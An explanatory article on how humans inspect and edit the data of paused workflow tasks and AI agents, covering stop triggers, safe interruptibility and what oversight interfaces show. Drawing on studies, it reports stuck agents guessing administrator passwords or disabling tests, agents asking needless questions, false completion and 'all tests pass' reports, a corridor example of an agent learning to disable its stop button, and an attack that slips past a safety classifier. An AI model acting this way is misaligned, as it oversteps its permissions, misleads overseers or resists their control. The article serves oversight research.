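# Inspecting and editing the data of a paused autonomous task as a means of human oversight

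## What a blocked task and its data context are

A human can oversee software that works on its own by inspecting and editing the data of a paused task. The software may be a workflow engine, which moves a business process such as an order or an insurance claim through predefined steps, or an AI agent, which chooses its steps as it goes. Either can stop partway because a step failed, a rule requires approval, the software needs an answer to a question, or a person paused it. In many systems, a human can then open the data the software is working from, change it and let the work continue, instead of only being able to leave the software alone or shut it off.

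### An order that stops at 99

*Variables and incidents*, Camunda's guide to its workflow engine, gives a small example of the whole procedure. An order arrives with an orderId of "1234" and an orderValue of "99". The process starts the payment, waits for a message that the payment has come in, and then reaches a branching point where the rule orderValue>=100 decides which path the order takes. The quotation marks around 99 make the value text, which the engine cannot compare with a number, so it halts the order and displays the error "Cannot compare values of different types: STRING and INTEGER".

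An operator opens the order in Operate, Camunda's monitoring screen, and reads the error. They click the edit icon beside orderValue, delete the quotation marks, save the change and start a retry. The engine evaluates the rule again and, since 99 is less than 100, moves the order on to a step called Ship Without Insurance.

The halted order is a *blocked task*, a task that has begun but not finished and will not take its next step until something outside it happens. Camunda's *Incidents* defines an incident as a process being stuck at a particular point and needing a user to resolve the problem. The operator is the *overseer*, the human who may inspect and edit the blocked task's data. To *resume* the task is to let it continue from its current data, edited or not. Resuming also shows the operator whether the repair worked, because the engine raises a new incident if the fault is still there.

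The *data context* is everything on record that is used to compute the task's next step. For the order, this is only two variables, the point it has reached in the process diagram, and the rule. *External state* is what the data context describes but does not contain, such as the goods in the parcel, the customer's money and the price the customer agreed to pay.

The type check that stopped the order does not verify any of those facts. If the operator had typed 990 by mistake, the rule would still have evaluated without error, and the order would have taken the other branch. If a real shop had charged the wrong sum before the halt, editing orderValue would not return the money. The shop would have to issue a refund, which is a *compensating action*, a later action that offsets an effect nobody can undo.

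In the example, the operator changes the task's live record. Many systems also save copies of the data context as the task runs. A saved copy from which the task can resume is a *checkpoint*. An overseer creates a *fork* by editing a copy of a checkpoint and continuing the task from it, leaving the original history intact.

### What an agent's data context holds

An *agent* is a program, today usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal. Camunda's *AI agents* describes a loop in which the model decides what to do next, which tools to use and when to stop. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that fetches a web page. A single call to a model along a fixed path does not count as an agent.

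The loop needs a much larger record than the order did. Camunda's *Monitor your AI agents* shows a sample record from a task in which a user asked an agent to visit Camunda's documentation site and describe it. The stored conversation begins with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, which include preferring tools over guessing and writing out its thinking before using a tool. Then come the user's request, the model's reasoning, and a call to a tool named Fetch_URL with the site's address as its argument. The full record also holds the tools' definitions and results, and bookkeeping such as the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) used so far.

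That tool call is a *pending action*, which is an action the task has chosen but not yet carried out. Here are the two data contexts side by side.

| Part of the data context | The halted order | An agent built on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | process diagram and its rule | system prompt, tool definitions, user's request |
| Variables | orderId, orderValue | whatever the surrounding process supplies |
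| Results of earlier steps | notice that the payment arrived | tool results, or references to them |
| Pending action | none at this halt | a tool call with its arguments |
| Message history | none | the conversation so far |
| Plan | none | a separate list, or sentences within the reasoning |
| Generated reasoning | none | text the model wrote before acting |

So the order lacks a message history, a plan and generated reasoning. In Camunda's sample, the plan is a sentence in the reasoning to the effect that the agent should fetch the page and then analyze it. The plan has no separate field.

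All of this is prose, which often repeats the same information. The site's address appears in the user's request, the reasoning and the tool call. An overseer who corrects it only in the request leaves two *stale values*, which were correct or consistent when the system recorded them but no longer are, because the world or another value changed. By contrast, orderValue could be corrected in one place, and only one rule depended on it.

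Where the record is stored also matters. According to Camunda's *Agent definitions and instances*, which documents the unreleased version 8.11, the engine by default stores a native agent's context as a process variable, like orderValue. Agents built with outside frameworks such as LangGraph instead keep their state in their own runtime and only send Camunda a report of it for display. That report is not the agent's data context, so editing it would not change the agent's next step.

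Even a genuine stored record can contain messages that are no longer part of the data context as defined above. By default, Camunda's agent component passes at most 20 messages to the model on each call, omitting the oldest first. An overseer can still rewrite an omitted message in the record, but the next call to the model will not include it.

### Four powers over a blocked task

Suppose an agent has chosen to fetch a web page and is waiting. An overseer might be able to do any of four things, which products often don't clearly distinguish.

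*Stopping* ends the task. The overseer needs to know only that it should not go on, and whatever the task was for stays undone.

*Approving or refusing* determines only whether the pending action, fetching the page, goes ahead. Everything that led the agent to choose this page stays in the data context, so after a bare refusal the agent may well choose something similar.

*Answering* means supplying the input a task is waiting for. In Camunda's *Monitor your AI agents with Operate*, the agent process pauses at a step called User Feedback, where a person either writes a follow-up request or ticks a box to confirm that the result is satisfactory, which finishes the process. The process design determines both the question and where the reply goes.

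*Editing* leaves that choice to the overseer, who picks which recorded item to change whether or not the task has flagged it.

The halted order shows why these are worth keeping apart. The engine had failed to choose a branch, so there was no pending action for the operator to approve or refuse. The screen displayed an error, not a question. The operator could cancel the order or edit it, but an oversight scheme with only approval buttons would have left cancellation as the only option.

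Overseers often combine these powers. An overseer who changes the address in the tool call and then lets the call run has edited the data context and then approved the action, even if one button does both. Unrestricted editing can also have the same effect as some of the other powers, because the overseer can delete the pending call or write in an answer that the task was waiting for. Editing is appealing because it can do so much, but for the same reason it needs more care than approving or rejecting an action.

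### Cases near the boundary

The programming language Common Lisp makes an unusually fine distinction between using a person's answer once and storing it in a variable. The online edition of its standard illustrates this under Common Lisp HyperSpec's *Function ABORT, CONTINUE, MUFFLE-WARNING, STORE-VALUE, USE-VALUE*. A program needs the variable A, which has no value, and halts. The person at the keyboard can choose use-value and type 12. The program then continues with 12, but A stays empty, so the next request for it halts the program again. If the person then chooses store-value and types 24, every later request for A returns 24.

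Both replies are answers because the program determined which variable they were about. The stored reply affects more of the task because it becomes part of the data context and is used in steps that the person may not have had in mind when typing it. If the person later changes 24 to 25 without being prompted, that is an edit.

Adding a chat message to the end of an agent's history also changes the data context, because the next call to the model will include it. The message is an answer if the agent was waiting for a reply, and otherwise a mild edit, since it removes nothing. If the message corrects an earlier false statement, the model receives both the statement and the later correction. Rewriting the false statement itself is a stronger intervention, as is inserting a tool result that no tool returned.

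Files are harder to classify because their status depends on whether the agent has read them. A file that the agent has not yet read belongs to external state. An overseer who changes it influences the task without editing its data context, and the task's own record need not show the change. Once the agent has read the file and the system has copied the text into a tool result, that copy is in the data context, and changing the file on disk only makes the copy stale.

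In Camunda's sample, fetching the page returns a reference to a document in a separate store. The reference includes an identifier, a size and a content hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text, which stops matching if the text changes). The document is still part of the data context if the engine will load it to compute the next step, because the data context includes whatever that step depends on, regardless of where it is stored.

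Changing the system prompt can have far-reaching effects. Camunda's agent component, for example, always includes the system prompt in the messages it sends to the model, however many others it drops. Changing the prompt in the blocked task's stored conversation is an edit to that task, whereas changing it in the configuration from which the system starts new tasks is a redesign of the agent. A configuration change affects the blocked task only if the system reads the configuration again when the task resumes.

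### Where the practice comes from

Programmers could do most of this to halted programs decades ago. Betty Holberton invented the breakpoint, a deliberate stopping place in a program, for ENIAC, an early digital computer. In June 1966, *Interactive debugging aids* (Wagner, 1966), a design document for the operating system Multics, covered nearly all of these operations. The user marks a place where the program will halt, then inspects the values of its variables. Typing "proceed" resumes the program, and "transfer" resumes it from a different point. A component called probe was to let the user modify data as well as examine them. Wagner also planned something very like checkpoints. The system could save the state of a process every 10 milliseconds, so that after a failure the user could go back to earlier states and search for clues.

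All this served to find faults. The manual for GDB, the GNU debugger, describes changing a variable's value as an experiment to find out whether correcting an apparent error would give correct results in the rest of the run. A programmer can usually experiment like this because the run can be thrown away, whereas the run of a customer's order ends with a parcel in the post.

Lisp, the family of languages that includes Common Lisp, let a program offer the repair. *Condition Handling in the Lisp Language Family* (Pitman, 2001) traces the idea from PL/I, an IBM language of the early 1960s, through Multics to the Lisp machines of the early 1980s, and then into Common Lisp. Pitman headed the committee that designed the Common Lisp mechanism. A program that cannot choose among several possible next steps presents them as *restarts*, which are named ways of continuing. Pieces of code called handlers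 get the first chance to pick one. If none does, the debugger normally shows the list to a person.

Common Lisp HyperSpec's *Macro CHECK-TYPE* contains an example from the standard that is very close to the orderValue case. A variable that should hold a positive integer holds the word FOO. The program halts and lets the person specify another value or abandon the computation. If the person specifies a value, the system stores it, checks its type, and halts again if the type is wrong. Unlike in Wagner's debugger, a programmer has to provide for each restart in advance. This makes restarts safer for someone unfamiliar with the program to use, but they do not help with a variable that nobody expected to be wrong.

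In the terms used above, Common Lisp had ways to stop, answer and edit, but Pitman also pointed out that it had no confirmation step before a handler acted. Even a doctor who is sure of what a patient needs, he wrote, will ask for permission before acting.

In business software, the subject arose from a complaint that workers could see too little. In *Case Handling*, van der Aalst, Weske and Grünbauer (2005) described the workflow systems of the time as putting work items in each person's in-tray and, when a worker opened one, showing only the information relevant to that activity. They called this context tunneling, blamed it for errors and inefficiency, and compared the worker to a surgeon who sees only the parts of a patient's record that concern the operation.

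Their alternative, case handling, presents the case as a whole and lets workers view, add and modify data before or after the activity to which the data belong, for instance as soon as a piece of information comes in. A designer can still restrict a data object so that workers can enter it only in certain activities. The surgeon is an analogy with no measurements behind it, and one of the three authors worked for the firm behind FLOWer, the case-handling product that the paper uses as its illustration. The complaint still applies to the halted order. An operator who sees only the error message and the variable can delete two quotation marks in a few seconds, but cannot know whether 99 is what the customer's order was worth.

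## When a task stops for a human, and whether it stops at the right time

An overseer can edit only a task that has stopped. Camunda's order stopped because its value was text instead of a number, but a wrong number would have gone through, and nobody would have had a reason to open the record. Five things commonly stop a task, and each misses different problems: a failed step, a stopping point the designer set in advance, a rule that fires on a risky action, a question from the agent, and a person pressing pause.

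### The five triggers

A workflow engine stops when a step fails because it cannot compute what comes next. Faults that produce no error do not stop it. An agent can continue even after an error, because a failed tool call usually comes back to it as another tool result, which it uses to choose its next action. The task then stops only if the agent, or the program around it, treats the failure as a reason to stop.

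Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, measured what agents do when they can't make progress without outside help. They took solvable software repair tasks and broke the environment, for instance by making the source folder read-only. For each fault, they specified what an agent would have to see and try before it had enough evidence that it was stuck. Across eight models, agents gathered that evidence in 98.6% of such runs, after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made another 38.9 tool calls on average, and 34% of runs continued until they hit a limit, normally the budget of 80 steps. Some agents guessed administrator passwords or disabled tests, and every such attempt that the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence that it was stuck.

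A stopping point fixed in advance doesn't depend on anyone's judgment at the time. In Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers, a sample expense workflow checks that the amount is positive and then waits for approval. It stops for every positive amount, however small, and the stop can't catch anything that goes wrong after approval. If nobody responds within seven days, the workflow reports that it is escalating to a manager and ends in an error.

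An agent could stop at a fixed point, such as the start, and ask all its questions before doing any work. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tried roughly this with Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, on database tasks with gaps in the instructions. The model's questions uncovered 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database but 11% when it had only the task description, because most of the gaps weren't visible until the work had begun.

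A rule on risky actions stops the task while the pending action is still in the record. Cloudflare, for example, lets a developer mark particular calls as requiring approval. But most rules apply to one call at a time, so they can miss harm that results from a series of calls. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, describes an agent that reads confidential material and later sends something outside the company. A rule may permit each action and still miss the leak. Tallam proposes rules that take the whole session into account and can do more than allow or deny a call, for instance by narrowing the agent's permissions or changing the call's arguments. The core of the design works, but Tallam has not tested the full system against a live agent benchmark.

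The rule can also be a trained classifier. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions of the company's coding agent on most plans use one from August 2026 instead of asking the user to approve each action. The classifier blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. A block often doesn't stop the task for a human, because the agent looks for another route. The agent goes back to asking for manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

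In Anthropic's test, the classifier blocked 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands. Willison (2026) noted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post on those figures, that the classifier missed the other 11%. He also described an attack that he thought no version of the classifier could catch, in which a package's instructions tell the agent to fetch some model files before running the tests, and the program that fetches them is malicious. The test used only dangerous commands, so it didn't measure how often the classifier blocks harmless ones.

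An agent that stops to ask a question can catch problems that no designer foresaw, but only if its processing registers the gap. The alternative is to act on an assumption without checking it, which *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with information removed, labels "false confidence". A human pause requires neither foresight nor the agent's cooperation, but someone must be watching and act quickly, because a pause can't stop a message that has already been sent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, the stretch between the agent starting work and stopping, lasts around 45 seconds, while one turn in a thousand lasts more than 45 minutes.

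### Needless stops and missed stops

A *needless stop* happens when the task waits for a human even though the agent could determine the next step from the data context or by checking something itself, and needs nobody's permission to take it. A *missed stop* happens when the task continues even though a human had information or authority that should have changed the next step.

Either error is easy to eliminate by committing the other, since a task that halts at every step misses nothing. So a figure for one error is close to meaningless without the other. Trinh and colleagues handle this for questions by scoring two quantities:

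$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{relevant questions}}{\text{questions asked}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{gaps resolved}}{\text{gaps in the task}}$$

The combined score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either one is low. An agent that asks fifty questions to resolve four of five gaps has a recall of 80%, a precision of 8% and a combined score of 14.5%.

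Needless stops also wear down the people who answer them. According to Anthropic's auto mode article, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits. In the company's experiment, paid testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic is presenting evidence for its own product, but a drop of that size suggests that a well-timed stop can still achieve nothing because too many needless ones came before it.

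### Questions that nobody needed to answer

*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studies needless stops in a setting small enough to establish which stops are needless. A model receives a one-line instruction, such as to ship the draft addressed to Sam, and a list of three items. It must either act on one item or ask one question. The scenarios come in pairs with the same instruction but different items, so that the request is clear in one and ambiguous in the other.

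The overseer that intervenes is a program, despite the paper's title. It has access to the right answer, applies a fixed rule, and issues a verdict and a correction. An independent person judged 60 episodes and agreed with it closely (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the verdicts seem sound. The experiment lacks a real overseer's log, with its delays, inconsistencies and unexplained changes of mind.

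The paper's introduction reports that the models studied ask needless questions on 82–93% of unambiguous requests. That range fits four of the five models, which asked on 84–90% when the researchers collected their data, but the fifth, Phi-4, asked on 36%. The researchers included only models that sometimes asked and sometimes acted on clear requests. This left five of thirteen candidate families, all with 14 billion parameters or fewer. The range therefore describes a few small models selected for having this fault and shouldn't be taken as a rate for agents in general.

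To study why the models ask, the researchers trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict whether the model was about to ask and whether the request was ambiguous. In four of the five models, the activations indicated that the request was clear even in episodes where the model asked. Shifting the activations along the ask-or-act direction turned 72–100% of needless questions into actions, depending on the model. Shifting them along the ambiguity direction changed almost nothing in the two models where the researchers tested both directions. Ambiguity detection already works in these models, so improving it is unlikely to reduce needless questions.

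Telling Qwen2.5-3B in the system prompt not to ask unnecessary questions made the fault worse in all three runs. Shifting the activations at run time, only when the probes indicated a clear request and an imminent question, cut total failures from 91, 86 and 95 per 200 episodes to 24, 17 and 16. However, it also suppressed two to four of about 93 legitimate questions per run, and the model acted on those ambiguous requests instead.

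Retraining on the overseer's corrections gave less predictable results. On Qwen, training all layers removed 11 to 14 legitimate questions out of roughly 100 in every run, though it met the researchers' criteria in nine of ten runs on the other four models. Training only the layers around the ask-or-act decision succeeded on Qwen in all three runs. On gemma-2-2b, the same method produced a model that never asked anything and acted on all 100 ambiguous requests. The researchers wrote down two rules for predicting which method would suit which model, and both failed.

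In the gemma result, missed stops entirely replaced needless ones. The study's headline measure is the overseer's burden, $B = (W + 2I)/N$, where $W$ is the number of episodes watched, $I$ the number of interventions and $N$ the total number of episodes. It counts an intervention the same whether the model asked a pointless question or shipped the wrong draft, though the researchers acknowledge that most overseers would much rather have the pointless question.

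In 45–67% of episodes, models asked a legitimate question, received the answer and asked again, because the program running them had left their earlier question out of the next prompt. Once the program included it, the repetition fell to zero in both models tested. The models' training wasn't the cause, so it's worth checking what the data context contained before retraining anything.

### Questions that nobody asked

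Trinh and colleagues' benchmark is probably the most direct test of whether agents fail to stop when they should. Annotators put three to five gaps (missing values, ambiguous requests or contradictions) in each of 300 coding and database tasks. The agent could question a simulated human, which supplied the missing information whenever a question addressed a gap. With all the information up front, four leading models solved 86–91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide whether to ask, GPT-5.3-Codex solved about 5% and Claude Opus 4.6 just under 40%. On the coding tasks, the best model solved roughly one in ten.

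Those pass rates overstate the problem a little, because the researchers designed the tasks so that a single unresolved gap causes failure. Recall is a fairer measure but was still poor, ranging from 14% for GPT-5.3-Codex to 61% for Opus on database tasks. On coding tasks, no model resolved more than about 36% of the gaps. The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing. Opus often did, and in 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment failures, it acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

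Asking more questions would not necessarily help. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan et al., 2026) tested four leading models on 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses, with some facts withheld. The models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that would change the best plan, and 32–41% of similarly worded facts that made no difference to it. An agent with that record misses necessary questions and asks unnecessary ones in the same conversation.

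*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), from the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, inserted correct clarifications at controlled points in more than 6,000 runs. Clarifications about the goal lost nearly all their value once the agent was 10% of the way through the task, while those about inputs kept their value until about halfway. After the midpoint, clarification of any kind left agents doing worse than if they had never asked. In 300 unscripted sessions, no model asked within the best window. A late answer joins a data context already full of work based on the wrong assumption. The study did not test whether returning to an earlier checkpoint and inserting the answer there recovers the lost value.

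Some missed stops are easy to prevent. When Chen and colleagues gave their agents a tool for handing the problem to a human, with instructions on when to use it, the share of stuck runs that hit a limit fell from 34% to 6.7%. The share of runs with an unsafe request after the evidence was available fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. The agents could already finish honestly by marking their work as unverified, so the tool did more than give them an honest way to stop.

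Qwen3-Coder-30B used the handoff tool in only about a fifth of stuck runs. For that model, the researchers added a monitor to the surrounding program that detected telltale sequences of errors and reminded the agent to review what work remained possible. Handoffs rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. When the fault was cleared after each accepted handoff, completed repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. The tool also caused some needless stops. In ten runs, the agent gave up on a temporary fault that a retry would have cleared. Nine of these runs used GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success on recoverable faults dropped from 70.1% to 63.7%.

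### Who stops agents in use

In all of these tests, the researchers planted the reason to stop. Anthropic's autonomy study instead covered ordinary use of Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. Full automatic approval also rose with experience, from roughly 20% of sessions among newer users to over 40% among those with 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to watching and stepping in, but concedes that experienced users may simply bring harder tasks, which need more human input.

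The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than humans interrupted it, and its questions increased faster than their interruptions as tasks became more complex. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reasons for the agent's questions and for human interruptions were as follows.

| Why the agent stopped itself | Share | Why humans interrupted it | Share |
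|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
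| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude sorted the stops into these categories, and the study did not determine whether any particular stop was warranted. Some of the interruptions in the 32% may well have made up for questions the agent should have asked, and some of the 35% may have been choices that the user didn't care about.

The figures also predate the change of default, when Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user chose otherwise. By the time of the auto mode article, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. The article doesn't update the interruption rates, so it's unclear how often people interrupt a task when a classifier approves the actions.

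### How training changes stopping

A learning agent that loses reward when interrupted may learn to avoid interruptions, for example by disabling the stop button. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) asked how to prevent an agent from learning to avoid or seek interruptions. Roughly, an agent is *safely interruptible* if interruptions during training don't change the behavior it eventually learns. In its notice *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) presented the work as a new approach to corrigibility, the problem of building agents that don't resist correction.

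Whether a learner has this property depends on a detail of how it learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate $Q(s,a)$, the future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, which yields reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, they move the estimate toward a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

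Here $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. In Sarsa, $a'$ is the action the agent takes next, whereas Q-learning uses the best available action even if the agent doesn't take it.

Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel by a short corridor for a reward of 10 or a long one for 8. A supervisor halts it in the short corridor half the time, and a halted delivery earns nothing. Ignoring discounting and exploration, Sarsa values the short corridor at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the robot learns to take the long one. If the robot could disable the stop button for a penalty of 1, Sarsa would value disabling it and taking the short corridor at 9, and the robot would learn to do that. Q-learning values the short corridor at 10 regardless of the interruptions, so disabling the button would only lower the value to 9. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that Sarsa needs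 only a small change, computing the target from the action the agent would have taken without the interruption.

The Q-learning robot keeps walking into the short corridor, and the supervisor keeps halting it. This is the right result if the stops are routine checks. But if the supervisor was trying to teach the robot to stay out, it has learned nothing, and Zavattari and colleagues want robots to learn from interventions.

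*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) covered a wider range of interference. A Markov decision process, the usual model of such problems, consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The paper's *modified-action* version adds a probability $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ that action $a$ occurs when the agent follows policy $\pi$ in state $s$. This can describe an overseer who swaps one action for another or halts the agent. *Discovering Agents* (2022) represents the same arrangement as a causal diagram, in which the agent's decision affects the world only through a second variable, the possibly overridden decision. In the diagram, the agent chooses without seeing the override.

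Langlois and Everitt found that, in the long run, some common algorithms ignore modifications completely, while others avoid, to varying degrees, those that reduce reward. In the corridor, Q-learning ignores the supervisor and ordinary Sarsa avoids him. A method that scores whole policies by the reward they collect, as evolutionary search does, would also favor disabling the button. A developer's choice of algorithm can therefore influence how an agent responds to being overridden.

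For agents built on language models, the useful question is what counts toward reward in training. Chen and colleagues note that developers train coding agents partly with rewards for patches that pass tests. If a run halted by a human receives no reward under such a scheme, the interruption lowers the score of the behavior that led to it, much as in Sarsa. They attribute over-persistence to this kind of training, which is plausible, but they compared finished models and did not vary the training. Two of their eight models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, never reached the step limit even without the handoff tool.

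Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an openly available model, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that found a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of gaps found. Precision and recall both improved on held-out tasks. Training on database tasks also improved the model's questions on coding tasks, and vice versa. The test sets had only 30 tasks per domain and the human was simulated, but the results are decent evidence that developers can train agents to stop at better moments.

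None of this work shows that a language-model agent interrupted during training learns to evade interruption, or that any practical training method guarantees it won't. The proofs describe behavior in the limit of endless learning. They also concern what an agent learns from being interrupted, but a language model can read in its instructions that someone may pause it and respond without ever having been paused.

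The formal models also leave out most of what an overseer can edit. Rewriting a pending tool call modifies an action in Langlois and Everitt's sense, but deleting a tool result or rewriting the plan changes the state from which the agent chooses. The agent may be able to tell from the remaining history that someone has made such a change.

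## What the overseer can and cannot see in a paused task

The overseer relies on the interface to find out what is wrong with a blocked task before editing it. A display is *complete* if it shows everything the next step depends on, *accurate* if what it shows matches both the stored data and the external state, and *intelligible* if a person can find the fault in the time available.

A display can meet two of these requirements and fail the third. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve people use Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that operates a web browser. One participant ordered a pizza with garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser held only two. The log was intelligible and complete, since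 it covered the step that mattered, but it was inaccurate. Checking the display against the stored log would not have exposed the error, because the log was wrong.

Another task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate, and only three of the six participants noticed. Participants in general found the record of the agent's steps verbose and repetitive.

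### Raw data, summaries and the agent's own reports

An interface can show the overseer four kinds of information about a task.

| What the interface shows | Completeness | Accuracy | Intelligibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw stored data | high, if it is what the model will receive | exact about the record, possibly stale about the world | poor when the record is long |
| Generated summary | leaves out detail | repeats errors in the record and may add its own | good, sometimes deceptively so |
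| Agent's progress report | covers few of the actions | varies with the stage of the task | very good |
| Fresh observation of external state | covers only what someone checks | high at the moment of checking | good if the check is specific |

Raw data are the best source on what the next step will use, if the interface shows what the model will receive. In long tasks, many agents replace their context with a summary when it fills up, a process called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times as often as specifications of what to build. An overseer who finds a prohibition in the full transcript therefore can't assume that it is still in the agent's context.

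OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, the launch page for the company's newest flagship model, acknowledges that compaction can lose details such as why a fix failed. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra can instead keep notes and search its earlier context. This preserves more detail, but it makes it harder to define what a complete display should include, because the next step may depend on old text that the agent hasn't looked up yet.

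Summaries written for the overseer are easier to read, but this can make faults harder to notice. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed participants finished tasks with one of three types of summary. Participants identified 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, so format alone may not explain the gap. Several people who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process looked reasonable.

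The third study linked the checklist to the full record. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly, against 35 of 48 with the ordinary record. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary record. The researchers had built the checklist from the agent's account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met received a green check mark. With twelve participants, the study can't rule out a modest improvement in accuracy, but the rise in misplaced confidence is a good reason to test such displays before relying on them.

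The agent's own report is shorter still. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final messages with logs of their tool calls, using a collection of 5,851 real coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions, the median report contained four claims, and on average a report referred to about 9% of the actions. Any readable report has to leave out most actions, but some also included claims that the log did not support, such as "All tests pass" in a session where the agent had searched the test files but never run them.

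When an agent departed from its plan, its report tended to resemble the abandoned plan more than the actions it had taken. Reports were also nearly as incomplete when the developer left the agent's code alone as when the developer later changed it, so an incomplete report is a poor warning sign. It remains unclear how often the reports' claims were false. A human coder found no supporting action for 63 of 99 claims, but the sample contained only claims that simple rules had failed to match. The model meant to judge such claims at scale agreed poorly with the human coder and was too lenient.

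### How often agents misreport their progress

Those reports came at the end of a session, but the overseer of a blocked task needs one from the middle. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) tested whether agents can say how far along they are at every stage. They used τ²-bench, a public benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer, and told the agent to end every message to the customer with a tag. The tag indicated that the agent needed information, was ready to act, had changed something but not finished, or had completed the task. To check the tags, they replayed the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment and read its state. That state doesn't show whether an agent that hasn't yet acted needs information or is ready to act, so they accepted either tag at that point.

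Eleven models ran the full set of telecom tasks, and a twelfth, Claude Opus 5, ran part of it. Of the eleven, four attached the tag to at most about 10% of their messages, and the other seven attached it to at least 93%. The results below are for five of the models that usually attached the tag.

| Model | Correct before acting | Correct partway through | Correct after completion |
|---|---|---|---|
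| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |

The figures for Sol and Astra ignore the formatting wrapper around their replies. Under the strict scoring rule, Astra would have scored zero throughout. Claude Opus 5 resembled Astra, with 94.7% correct partway through a task and 63.6% after completion. So the newest models are much better in the middle of a task, but they often report finished work as unfinished.

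For the five models that did worst partway through a task, 82–90% of the wrong tags at that point named a stage before the agent had taken any action. An overseer about to edit the task who reads that the agent is ready to act will assume that it hasn't changed the customer's account yet, when it already has. Most of the remaining errors claimed completion too early. In a separate version of the benchmark without a customer, one agent declared a connection fixed at 27.5 megabits per second when the task required at least 200.

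A real conversation reaches each stage at unpredictable points, so StageIF uses 12 scripted scenarios with fixed histories. In one, the agent must move a meeting and then notify the participants, with a report due after the move. Across seven models, 0–34.5% of reports were correct after the first of two steps and 54–98% once the task was finished. Much of this gap came from agents that omitted the report or called the next tool instead, so it partly reflects failure to follow a reporting rule rather than inability to identify the stage.

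While the task was paused after its first step, the researchers withdrew the tool needed for the second and added a note that another system would handle that step. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models, although nobody had carried out the second step. The researchers acknowledge that some models may have meant only that nothing remained for them to do. A follow-up tested the two changes separately, and each increased false reports. An overseer who removes a risky tool during a pause, or passes a step to a colleague, makes much the same change and should be wary of the agent's next report.

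Asking again doesn't help much either. When the researchers repeated the question after 820 false reports of completion, the agents gave the same wrong answer all 820 times. When the researchers deleted the wrong tag from the history before asking, no model was correct more than 0.6% of the time. In cases where agents had left out the tag, a direct question recovered the right stage 98% of the time, but the right answer was the same every time, so an agent that always gave that answer would have scored 100%.

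These reports matter because software often acts on similar signals. Of 17 agent frameworks that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 13 let something the model generates determine whether a task continues or stops. The signal can also end up in the stored data. In OpenHands, an open-source framework for coding agents, any reply that contains text and no tool call sets the task's status to "finished", even if the agent has stopped partway through the task. An overseer who opens the raw record then sees "finished" in a field that looks independent of the agent's output.

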